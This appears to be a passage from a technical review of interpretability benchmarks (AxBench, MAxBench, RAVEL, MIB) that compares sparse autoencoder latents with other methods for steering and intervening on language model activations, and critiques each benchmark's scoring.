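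### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

SAE-A chooses latents by the texts they respond to. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue that steering calls for a different kind of latent. They distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to write certain words. To find the output features, they calculate an output score:

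1. Compare the latent's decoder direction with the directions the model uses to predict each token, and list the 20 tokens that match best. For a latent about hair, the list includes "hair", "Hair" and "hairs".
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the latent.
3. Find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. Let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and compute $(1-r/V)\,p$.
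4. Subtract the same quantity for the model without the intervention.

A score near 1 means that amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to write one of the expected tokens. The calculation needs no labelled examples and very little compute.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering did not make the model write "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an output score of 0.81 and is associated with hair, though it does not fire mainly on words about hair. Steering with this latent at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, input features were most common in the early layers and output features in the late ones. Few latents scored highly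 on both measures.

This helps explain why SAE-A failed at steering. Choosing latents by detection favours input features, which often have little influence on the model's output. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern for ablation.

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often the steered model wrote any of the 20 listed tokens. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the count, from 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines the output score. Their AxBench experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, is better evidence because the judge looks for the concept in the latent's label.

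| Steering score on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled latents, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Labelled latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original results, but their rerun scored much higher than the original even without filtering. They suggest that different instructions or instability in the judge may explain this. Compared with the rerun, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The comparison with ReFT-r1 is also doubtful, because its score comes from the original experiment. If the new set-up raised the latents' scores, it might have raised ReFT-r1's too.

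Filtering also makes the comparison uneven because it removes concepts. Each AxBench concept comes with one latent, and if that latent fails the filter, the concept drops out of the average. The other methods' averages still include all 500 concepts. If every removed concept counted as a zero, filtering would improve the average only if at least 54% of the concepts survived at layer 20 and at least 82% at layer 31. The surviving concepts may also be easier for every method, since a high output score requires a latent that promotes specific words. A fair test would score prompting and difference in means on the same surviving concepts.

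The result supports the claim that some latents steer much better than the AxBench average suggests, and that researchers can identify many of them without labels. It does not show that a dictionary contains a good steering latent for every concept a user might name.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, first released in October 2025, tested whether latents that people can understand also steer well. If they did, researchers could simply choose the most interpretable dictionary. The study used 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

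For the interpretability score, a language model describes a latent after seeing some of the texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will do so. The autoencoder's score is the model's average accuracy over 100 latents. Wang and colleagues compared this score with the average AxBench steering score using Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this correlation is the share of autoencoder pairs in which the more interpretable one steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse.

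The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship is real but weak, and differences in sparsity may explain much of it. Among autoencoders of similar sparsity, the average correlation was only 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest group, with about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative for the two least sparse groups. These figures compare whole dictionaries, so they do not show whether more interpretable latents within a dictionary steer better.

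Wang and colleagues also propose another way to choose latents. They amplify each latent after a neutral opening, measure how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changes, whatever that token is, and keep the latents with the most extreme changes. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing latents by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, respectively. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but these averages imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%.

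After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues infer that interpretability and steering are unrelated among the latents that steer best, but noise could also explain the result. In the first version of the paper (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), some of the selected sets contain only one to five latents. The researchers tried several sets for each autoencoder and kept the one with the best steering score. A maximum over such small sets depends heavily on chance, and chance variation weakens any correlation. The results for individual designs look erratic. For one design on Gemma-2-9B, latents chosen by output score reached 0.389 while those chosen by the new method reached 0.143, the reverse of the overall pattern.

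Combining latents does not easily fix a bad choice of latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents and steered with increasing numbers of the top-ranked ones. Steering did not improve steadily as more latents were added under any of the rankings. Beyond some point, latents with little or negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

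Latents also differ in how strongly they must be steered to change a model's behavior. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured the smallest strength at which a latent raised a model's rate of refusing harmful requests by ten percentage points. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 latents never reached this target, and the rest needed strengths from 2 to 10. Latents whose directions were close to those of other latents tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in that layer and −0.55 in a layer of Gemma-2-9B.

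Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one latent's direction also steers along those of its neighbours. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units along one also adds 2 units along the other. Several neighbours related to refusal could together produce the effect. They did not test this explanation directly, and their automatic check recognised only 57.5% of refusals. If they are right, successful steering is weaker evidence about a single latent than it seems, because the whole neighbourhood may be responsible for the effect.

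### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

The replies by Arad and Wang still rely on labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use human labels instead. Their texts come from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They look for latents in Gemma-2-9B that match these tags.

For each post, they calculate the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and they predict the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They then score each pair of a latent and a tag with a version of F1 that does not depend on how common the tag is. Let $R$ be recall, $q$ the share of posts without the tag on which the latent gives a false alarm, and $\pi_0$ an assumed frequency for the tag. The score is

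$$F1_{\pi_0}=\frac{2R}{1+R+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,q}.$$

Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which heavily penalizes false alarms. A latent that detects half of the baseball posts and gives false alarms on one in 1,000 other posts scores 0.40. If $\pi_0$ were 0.5, it would score 0.67. They suspect this strictness helps because users often leave out tags for minor topics. For example, a post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without the tag "Europe". A high threshold selects posts where the topic is prominent.

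Jørgensen and Hansen discard tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs for each forum. For each pair, they choose a steering strength using some instructions and test it on others. They say this differs from AxBench, which they describe as using one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues state that they also chose the strength separately for each concept, so choosing it separately cannot explain the difference in results.

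On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA, the fine-tuning method that scored 0.602 and 0.580 in the original tests on Gemma-2-9B. They still did worse than prompting. Two checks make the result more convincing. A random sample of 100 latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as in the original paper, so a more lenient judge or procedure is unlikely to account for the gain. The researchers also set their thresholds using one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four other forums for testing.

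Part of the improvement comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than a long description of a token pattern. But easier concepts cannot explain all of the improvement, because the gap between latents and prompting in how often answers contained the concept mostly closed with the tags and remained large with Neuronpedia's labels.

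Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so these latents steered well mainly because they detected human-written tags well. This seems to contradict the AxBench finding that better detection did not help steering, but the detection tests were very different. SAE-A only had to separate 72 texts by GPT-4o mini from 72 texts by Gemma, which it could do by style or subject. A latent in the newer study had to pick out one topic among many in human-written posts, with very few false alarms. Strict detection tests on realistic text may therefore be a better guide to steering than AxBench suggests. The evidence is limited to Gemma, since the same method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

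Some of the steering scores are too low and others too high. One latent, tagged "training", made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, perhaps because the tag alone leaves the kind of training unclear. When asked for names for a video channel about applying to graduate school, a model steered with a dinosaur latent suggested names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge still gave full marks for relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen found in a small trial that students rated some aspects more generously than the language model judge did, but found no clear evidence of bias towards a particular method.

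The most important difference from AxBench is how the concepts are selected. Wu and colleagues fix a list of concepts and average over all of them, including those whose latents fail. Jørgensen and Hansen search all combinations of latents and tags, then steer with the 50 best pairs from each forum, so they leave out any tag with no good latent. Their result shows that dictionaries contain latents that both detect and produce recognisable topics, but not how often a user who needs a particular topic will find one. Measuring that would require choosing the tags in advance and counting a tag without a suitable latent as a failure.

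## MAxBench: holding out members of a concept

A latent for baseball only has to make the model write about baseball, but a latent for "animals" has to cover many members. On AxBench, a latent that put a lion into every answer would get a full score for "animals", although it has nothing to do with birds or fish. MAxBench, which Appapogu and colleagues released in September 2026, tests concepts that have many members. A representation is *exclusive* if it produces the concept and nothing else, and *complete* if it can produce all of the concept's members. The lion latent is exclusive but not complete. The two properties are counterparts of precision and recall.

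### Thirty animals, some of them missing

The benchmark has six concepts. Animals, countries, vehicles and plants divide into categories, while days of the week and years have an order. The animals are five each of mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects. For each member of a concept, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences that end in its name, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." The researchers drop the last word and record the activation just before it, where the model should be about to name the member. Small models often predict something else. Gemma-3-1B's top prediction was right for 40% of the plant prompts, compared with 82% for Gemma-3-27B.

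Each method then has to work from an incomplete list. The four concepts with categories have ten splits each. Five leave out a whole category, such as birds, and the other five leave out individual members from across the categories. For days and years, the researchers leave out random values. The test runs as follows:

1. Recover a representation of the concept from the remaining members. It may be a direction, a subspace or a curve.
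2. Sample points from it. For a subspace, a point is $s=b+Lq$, where the columns of $L$ are the directions, $b$ is an offset that moves the subspace away from zero, and $q$ holds random numbers from a bell curve around zero.
3. While the model answers an everyday instruction, move its activation $h$ part of the way to the sampled point: $h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s$.
4. Repeat this with 30 points for each of five instructions, which gives 150 answers.
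5. Have a language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, give each answer AxBench's three scores for concept, fluency and instruction-following.
6. List every member of the concept that the answers mention, and compute a diversity score.

Six of the ten methods supply both directions and an offset. Paired difference in means averages the activations for each animal, takes the difference between every pair of averages, and keeps the main directions among those differences. Its offset is the mean over all the animals. Principal component analysis, factor analysis and two kinds of linear probe find their directions in other ways but use the same sort of offset. The sixth method is the mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied to language models. MFA divides activations into thousands of regions without using labels, and gives each region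 its own centre and a few directions.

Three methods have no offset: the ordinary difference in means, ReFT-r1 and the sparse autoencoder. For the autoencoder, the researchers take up to 16 latents whose firing best matches the concept label and use their decoder directions. The tenth method, a curve, applies only to days.

### Scoring variety

The diversity score uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If a share $p_i$ of all the animals mentioned are of type $i$, the entropy is

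$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy is zero if the answers only ever mention one type, and $\ln n$ if they mention $n$ types equally often. MAxBench computes it once for individual animals and once for categories, divides each value by its maximum, and adds the results. The maximum is $\ln 150$ for individual animals, because there are 150 answers, and $\ln 7$ for categories, because there are six categories plus "other", which covers cases like dragons.

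| Animals mentioned, all equally often | Individual part | Category part | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions and tigers | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Lions, eagles, salmon and bees | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| The 25 listed animals that are not birds | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| All 30 listed animals | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.60 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the score. If a representation fitted without birds never produces a bird, its score drops by only 0.13. This is because the score rises with variety in general and gives held-out members the same weight as the others. The published averages also combine the two kinds of split, so they do not show how much harder it is to recover a whole missing category.

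The final MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, on a scale from 0 to 2. Diversity can only be measured across a set of answers, so MAxBench averages each of the other three scores over the set before combining them. This makes it more lenient than AxBench. If half the answers repeat "lion" over and over and the other half are fluent but mention no animal, every answer scores zero on AxBench, but concept and fluency both average 1 on MAxBench. On Gemma-3-1B, the autoencoder's deficit relative to paired difference in means looks smaller on MAxBench (0.99 against 1.59) than on AxBench (0.43 against 1.22).

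### Results on four models

| Method | Centre of the samples | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Paired difference in means | concept's mean | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis | concept's mean | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| MFA | centre of one region | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Random directions | concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
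| Ordinary difference in means | zero | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | zero | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| ReFT-r1 | zero | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

Prompting did badly on Gemma-3-1B because the model often failed to include the concept it was told to write about. Prompting came first on the three larger models, though not on every measure. On Qwen-3.5-4B, its answers had more variety among individual members than those of paired difference in means (0.78 against 0.70), but less among categories (0.62 against 0.80).

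The table gives each method's score at its best number of directions. Appapogu and colleagues tuned their settings on five instructions and tested on five others, but they do not state which set they used to choose the best number. If they used the test set, it probably inflated the scores only slightly. For paired difference in means on Gemma-3-1B, scores varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the five options differed only by chance, picking the best would raise a mean over ten splits by about 0.04. That is much smaller than the lead of 0.60 over the autoencoder, but about as large as the differences among the top five methods, which scored between 1.54 and 1.59.

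A control with random nouns gave a more worrying result. Appapogu and colleagues ran the multi-dimensional methods on a list that included "rain", "door" and "bread", which should have no shared structure. On Gemma-3-27B, some real concepts scored lower than this list. The control's score may have been raised by everyday nouns turning up in ordinary answers anyway, but a high score on that model is still weak evidence that a method has found a concept.

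### What the offset contributes

In the table, the methods centred at zero do much worse than paired difference in means and factor analysis. Appapogu and colleagues tested how much of this gap is due to the offset by running the same methods with and without it. On all four models, sampling around the concept's mean worked better than sampling around zero.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries. The first is about 10 for every text, and the second is 3 for texts about animals and 0 for others, so the animal direction is $(0,1)$. Adding three units of it to an ordinary activation, $(10,0)$, gives $(10,3)$, which is what an animal text produces. MAxBench instead samples a point on the line through zero in the animal direction, at a length typical of real activations, such as $(0,10)$. Moving halfway from $(10,0)$ to that point gives $(5,5)$, which halves the entry that all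 texts share. Moving halfway to the concept's mean, $(10,3)$, gives $(10,1.5)$ and leaves the shared entry unchanged.

Real activations have a shared component of this kind. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) describes them as typically offset from zero in a consistent direction. For this reason, Shafran and colleagues move activations towards the centre of a region, which is a location, but add directions, which describe changes. Appapogu and colleagues tried adding single directions but stopped because the answers kept returning to the same few members. Their choice favours completeness but may reduce exclusivity.

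The autoencoder may also be at a disadvantage because of how its latents are sampled. They never take negative values, but the appendix describes drawing their strengths from a bell curve and does not mention excluding the negative half. If negative strengths were included, half of the samples for a single latent would push the model away from the latent's concept. ReFT-r1's results also suggest that the procedure lowers the scores of directions. On AxBench, where the intervention was to add the direction, ReFT-r1 steered far better than the latents, but on MAxBench it scored below them on every model.

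The autoencoder performs well among the methods centred at zero. It beat the ordinary difference in means on three of the four models, although by only 0.02 on Llama-3.1-8B, and it could use up to 16 directions while the difference in means used one. So the gap of 0.60 on Gemma-3-1B is poor evidence that the latents point in worse directions than the alternatives.

Treating the latents better might not close the gap, however. Shafran and colleagues steered by adding latents, tried both signs and kept the better one. The centres of their regions still did better than the latents in most settings, with about twice the median score on Gemma-2-2B. The two methods' labels came from different procedures, which could explain part of this difference.

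A centre also has to fit the concept. MAxBench uses only the MFA region that best matches the concept, and this method scored below the autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. One region may cover only part of a concept. When Shafran and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 670 regions, 61% had at least one neighbour with the same theme.

The random-directions baseline tests the centre on its own by adding random noise around the concept's mean. On Gemma-3-1B, this scored 1.39 and produced about as much variety as the best methods, so variety on that model is little evidence that a method's directions encode the differences between animals. The same noise failed on the other models, and on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B it also ruined the text, with fluency scores of 0.64 and 0.27 out of 2. Despite these failures, the centre could still be right, because noise in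 every direction at once may be too disruptive for any centre to help.

### One concept, many latents

Even with a suitable offset, a handful of latents may be too few to represent a concept with many values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, using layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which MAxBench also uses. They distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a concept such as the days of the week. A small, fixed group of latents can span the whole concept, with strengths that vary from day to day, or each latent can cover only part of the concept. The dictionaries they trained fell between the two but were closer to the second, with different latents responding to different days. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

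This could limit completeness on MAxBench, which allows at most four directions for days. If four latents each produced a single, different day, diversity could not exceed 1.42. But the total could still reach 1.82 with perfect marks on the other three scores, and the autoencoder scored between 0.54 and 1.40 on days, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

One candidate is the choice of latents, which MAxBench selects by detection, as SAE-A did, and not by their effect on the output. About 60% of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled at random had an output score below 0.01. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* suggests also including latents whose directions resemble a probe's, since these tended to steer about equally well. That might recover parts of a concept that a ranking by detection leaves out.

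### Days on a curve

The activations for the seven days lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. The curve method fits a smooth loop through the average activation for each day and samples points along it. Appapogu and colleagues report that it did best on days overall, but the scores are less clear. It led on Gemma-3-27B with 1.93, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 1.71 against 1.81 for paired difference in means. It also had an advantage in the main comparison, because it used all seven days while the other methods had some held out. With days held out, the curve method's scores fell to 1.64 on Qwen-3.5-4B, 1.69 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.84 on Gemma-3-27B, compared with 1.72, 1.80 and 1.84 for factor analysis under the same condition.

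The points between days on the ring are also unlikely to mean anything. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train.

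When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring from an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and moving quickly between days. Steering from a late layer changed the output more smoothly. A curve can therefore score well on MAxBench by passing through seven good locations, regardless of the points between them.

### Members that nobody supplied

Appapogu and colleagues also count how often the steered models name members that were not on the list:

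| Model and method | Animals | Countries | Plants | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, paired difference in means | 72 | 36 | 66 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-1B, MFA | 61 | 65 | 46 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-1B, sparse autoencoder | 36 | 24 | 59 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-27B, paired difference in means | 35 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MFA | 19 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B, sparse autoencoder | 57 | 51 | 46 | 56 |

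On Gemma-3-27B, the autoencoder produced more unseen members than any other method for each of the four concepts. This is the best result for latents in the benchmark, and it suggests that they can capture parts of a concept missing from the selection examples. The result is less surprising than it would be for difference in means, because the autoencoder's training text presumably included many mentions of penguins and sharks.

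The counts don't show whether a method recovers a missing category. In the paper's main text, a member counts if it is absent from the examples in that split, so an eagle counts when birds are held out. But in the appendix, a member counts only if it is absent from the benchmark's full list, so an eagle, which is on that list, never counts. Under either definition, 50 new breeds of dog would count as much as 50 new birds. A direct test would hold out the birds and count only birds.

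## RAVEL and MIB: changing one attribute and leaving the rest

Steering in AxBench and MAxBench can push an activation further than ordinary text would, and may change much more than the concept. In RAVEL and MIB, researchers instead copy a feature's value from the model's activations on one text into its activations on another. Most of the tasks also test whether this leaves other information unchanged.

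### Moving Tokyo's country into Paris

Researchers call this kind of copying an interchange intervention. Testing a feature that supposedly carries a city's country takes five steps:

1. Run the model on a source text, "Tokyo is a large city", and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in one layer.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, "Paris is in the country of", up to the same layer.
3. In the activation at the last token of "Paris", replace the feature's part with Tokyo's and keep the rest.
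4. Let the model finish. It should now answer "Japan" instead of "France".
5. Do the same with the base prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

Suppose the feature consists of $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix $W$. The new activation is then

$$h'=h_{\text{Paris}}+WW^{\top}(h_{\text{Tokyo}}-h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

For example, suppose the activation is $(1,2)$ for Paris and $(6,2)$ for Tokyo, and the feature is the single direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The two cities differ by $(5,0)$, which has a component of 3 along that direction, so $h'=(1,2)+3\times(0.6,0.8)=(2.8,4.4)$. The new activation matches Tokyo's along the feature's direction and Paris's at right angles to it. However, it may be an activation that no text produces. Its second entry is 4.4, although that entry is 2 for both cities.

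Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turn the last two steps into scores. *Cause* is the share of country questions on which the answer changes to the source city's country. *Iso*, for isolation, is the share of questions about another attribute that the model still answers correctly for the base city, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso}).$$

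One subspace for "country" changed the country in 83.8% of cases but left the other attributes alone in only 30.1%, so it scored about 57%. Another changed the country in 65.6% of cases and left the other attributes alone in 82.7%, for a score of about 74%.

A score near 50% is weak evidence that an intervention isolates an attribute. An intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of about zero and an Iso as high as the model's ordinary accuracy, which was about 95% in these experiments, so it would score about 48%. An intervention that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect would have a Cause near 100% and an Iso near zero, and would also score about 50%.

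### Five kinds of entity

RAVEL covers 23 attributes:

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
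| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues tested the language model Llama2-7B on 2,800 of these entities, chosen because the model knew their attributes well. They split the data in two ways. The first split divides the entities, with half for fitting, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing, and keeps the prompts the same. The second divides the prompts in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same.

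Linear probes usually generalize much worse to new entities than to new prompts. With familiar entities in new prompts, they identified nearly every attribute almost perfectly. With new entities, their accuracy was 96% for continents, 78% for countries, 18% for latitudes and 0% for past tenses. The past-tense result was unavoidable because every verb has its own past tense, and a probe cannot predict a label that was not in its training data. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it copies the value from the source text instead of predicting a label.

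### Learning which part to swap

The most successful methods in RAVEL learn their directions from the interchange itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with $k$ random perpendicular directions and performs the swap on a pair of texts. It then adjusts the directions by gradient descent to reduce the loss

$$L=-\ln p(\text{expected answer}\mid h'),$$

and repeats this over many pairs while the model's own weights stay fixed. If the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.2 after the swap, the loss is 1.61. At 0.9 it is only 0.11. Huang and colleagues also introduced a multi-task version, which adds a loss for answers that should stay the same, such as "French". The two "country" subspaces above came from the ordinary version and the multi-task version, in that order.

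Huang and colleagues also varied the number of directions, trying 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 out of a possible 4,096, and one of the larger sizes worked best for most attributes. A "feature" here can therefore span up to half the dimensions of the activation space, whereas a latent has one direction. A later variant of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of directions during training.

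| Method | How it finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | copies everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | a probe selects components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | a probe selects latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | learns a subspace whose removal hides the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Neuron mask | learns which neurons to swap | 52.2% | 49.8% |
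| DAS | learns directions to swap | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task neuron mask | also learns to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Multi-task DAS | also learns to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

On average, the latents did about as well as an intervention that changes nothing, but they failed in two different ways. For new cities, swapping the "language" latents had hardly any effect, changing the language in only 5% of cases and leaving other attributes alone in 92%. Swapping the "country" latents changed the country in 70% of cases but preserved other attributes in only 40%.

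These results are weak evidence against today's dictionaries. Huang and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on only 100,000 sentences for each entity type. They also chose latents by detection, and the steering experiments suggest that detection poorly predicts a latent's effect. The swap passed the whole activation through the autoencoder, so reconstruction errors alone could change answers.

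Some low isolation scores may reflect the model's knowledge rather than a poor feature. All the supervised methods had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. If Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese, and a model that infers the language from the country would give that answer, which RAVEL counts as an error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes.

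### From stored facts to steps in a calculation

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extends this approach to the intermediate steps of a task. One of its two tracks concerns which model components matter for a task. The other, the causal-variable track, tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable.

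For each task, MIB provides a simple algorithm that the model might be following. In a multiple-choice question, the algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the correct option in the base question is the fourth, labelled D, and the correct option in the source question is the second, labelled K. Copying the position from the source question into the base question should make the model answer B, the label of the base question's second option. Copying the answer letter should make it answer K. A subspace that mixes up the two variables will fail one of these tests.

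The addition task is about carrying the one. The base is 17 + 25, where the units add up to more than ten, and the source is 30 + 47, where they do not. Copying only the carry from the source to the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

A submission consists of a transformation of the activation, its inverse, and a list of the transformed entries that carry the variable. The transformation is a rotation for DAS and the identity for plain neurons. For an autoencoder, the encoder is the transformation and the decoder serves as its inverse. The score for most tasks is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

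Participants fit their method on training data, choose settings on validation data and can check their progress on a public test set. The organisers score the uploaded files on a private test set. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that addition has 34,400 training examples and 1,000 in each test set, while the multiple-choice task about the colours of objects has 110 training examples and 50 in each test set. With 50 independent examples, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences on that task mean little.

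### Latents against plain neurons

Mueller and colleagues used the public dictionaries Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They selected latents with a mask trained to make the swap succeed and trained the same kind of mask on plain neurons. This removes two of the weaknesses in the earlier RAVEL comparison. The table gives each method's accuracy in its best layer, first for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.1-8B.

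| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: answer letter | 97 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 90 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour questions: position | 93 / 91 | 84 / 73 | 65 / 65 | 77 / 68 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 94 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 89 / 94 | 100 / 100 |
| Science questions: position | 88 / 84 | 80 / 82 | 70 / 67 | 74 / 72 |
| Addition: carry | 35 / 65 | 43 / 58 | 44 / 55 | 35 / 45 |
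| City: continent | 85 / 83 | 71 / 80 | 72 / 72 | 62 / 62 |
| City: country | 67 / 64 | 65 / 59 | 56 / 57 | 57 / 53 |
| City: language | 70 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 59 / 57 | 56 / 57 |

Latents beat neurons in only three of these 16 comparisons, each time by one point. When scores were averaged over all layers, latents did worse than neurons in all 16. Principal components did not generally improve on neurons either.

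In the multiple-choice task, a high score for the answer letter is weak evidence that a method works, because copying the whole activation also reaches 100% in some layer. Position is a more informative test, and there the latents did worse than copying the whole activation in both models and on both sets of questions. Either the mask selected the latents poorly or the dictionaries lose some of the information about position.

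MIB includes RAVEL's questions about a city's country, continent and language. Half ask about an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so doing nothing scores at least 50%. The "country" latents score only slightly higher, at 56% and 57%. DAS reaches 67% and 64%, which is also far from a clean separation.

On the addition task, doing nothing would score about 25%, since a quarter of the pairs require no change. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance level and the Llama results as faint signs of success. Llama represents a number such as 42 as one token, while Gemma splits it into digits, which may explain the difference. The models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that a linear subspace cannot capture.

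In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary". Mueller and colleagues looked for two variables in GPT-2 small, the repeated name and its position. They scored predictions of the model's preference between the two names by their squared error, so lower is better. DAS had errors of 2.08 for the name and 2.20 for the position, compared with 2.35 and 2.22 for masked neurons. They did not test an autoencoder on this task.

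DAS did best overall, but it had an advantage because it learned its directions for each variable. The comparison between latents and neurons is fairer, because both were learned without reference to these variables and selected with the same masking method. Its result is also more serious for autoencoders, which are meant to provide better units than neurons.

Lack of supervision does not fully explain the latents' poor performance. Shafran and colleagues' mixture of factor analysers also learns without labels, yet it did better than sparse autoencoders on MIB's city and colour questions and beat the neuron mask on five of eight tasks. SAEBench, a suite for comparing autoencoders with one another, includes its own version of RAVEL.

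### Submissions since the first results

The causal-variable track of the 2025 shared task received two submissions, both from one team, which extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler one raised the best score for a city's country from 64% to 79%, for its language from 70% to 79% and for its continent from 83% to 89%. The best score for the carry stayed at 65%.

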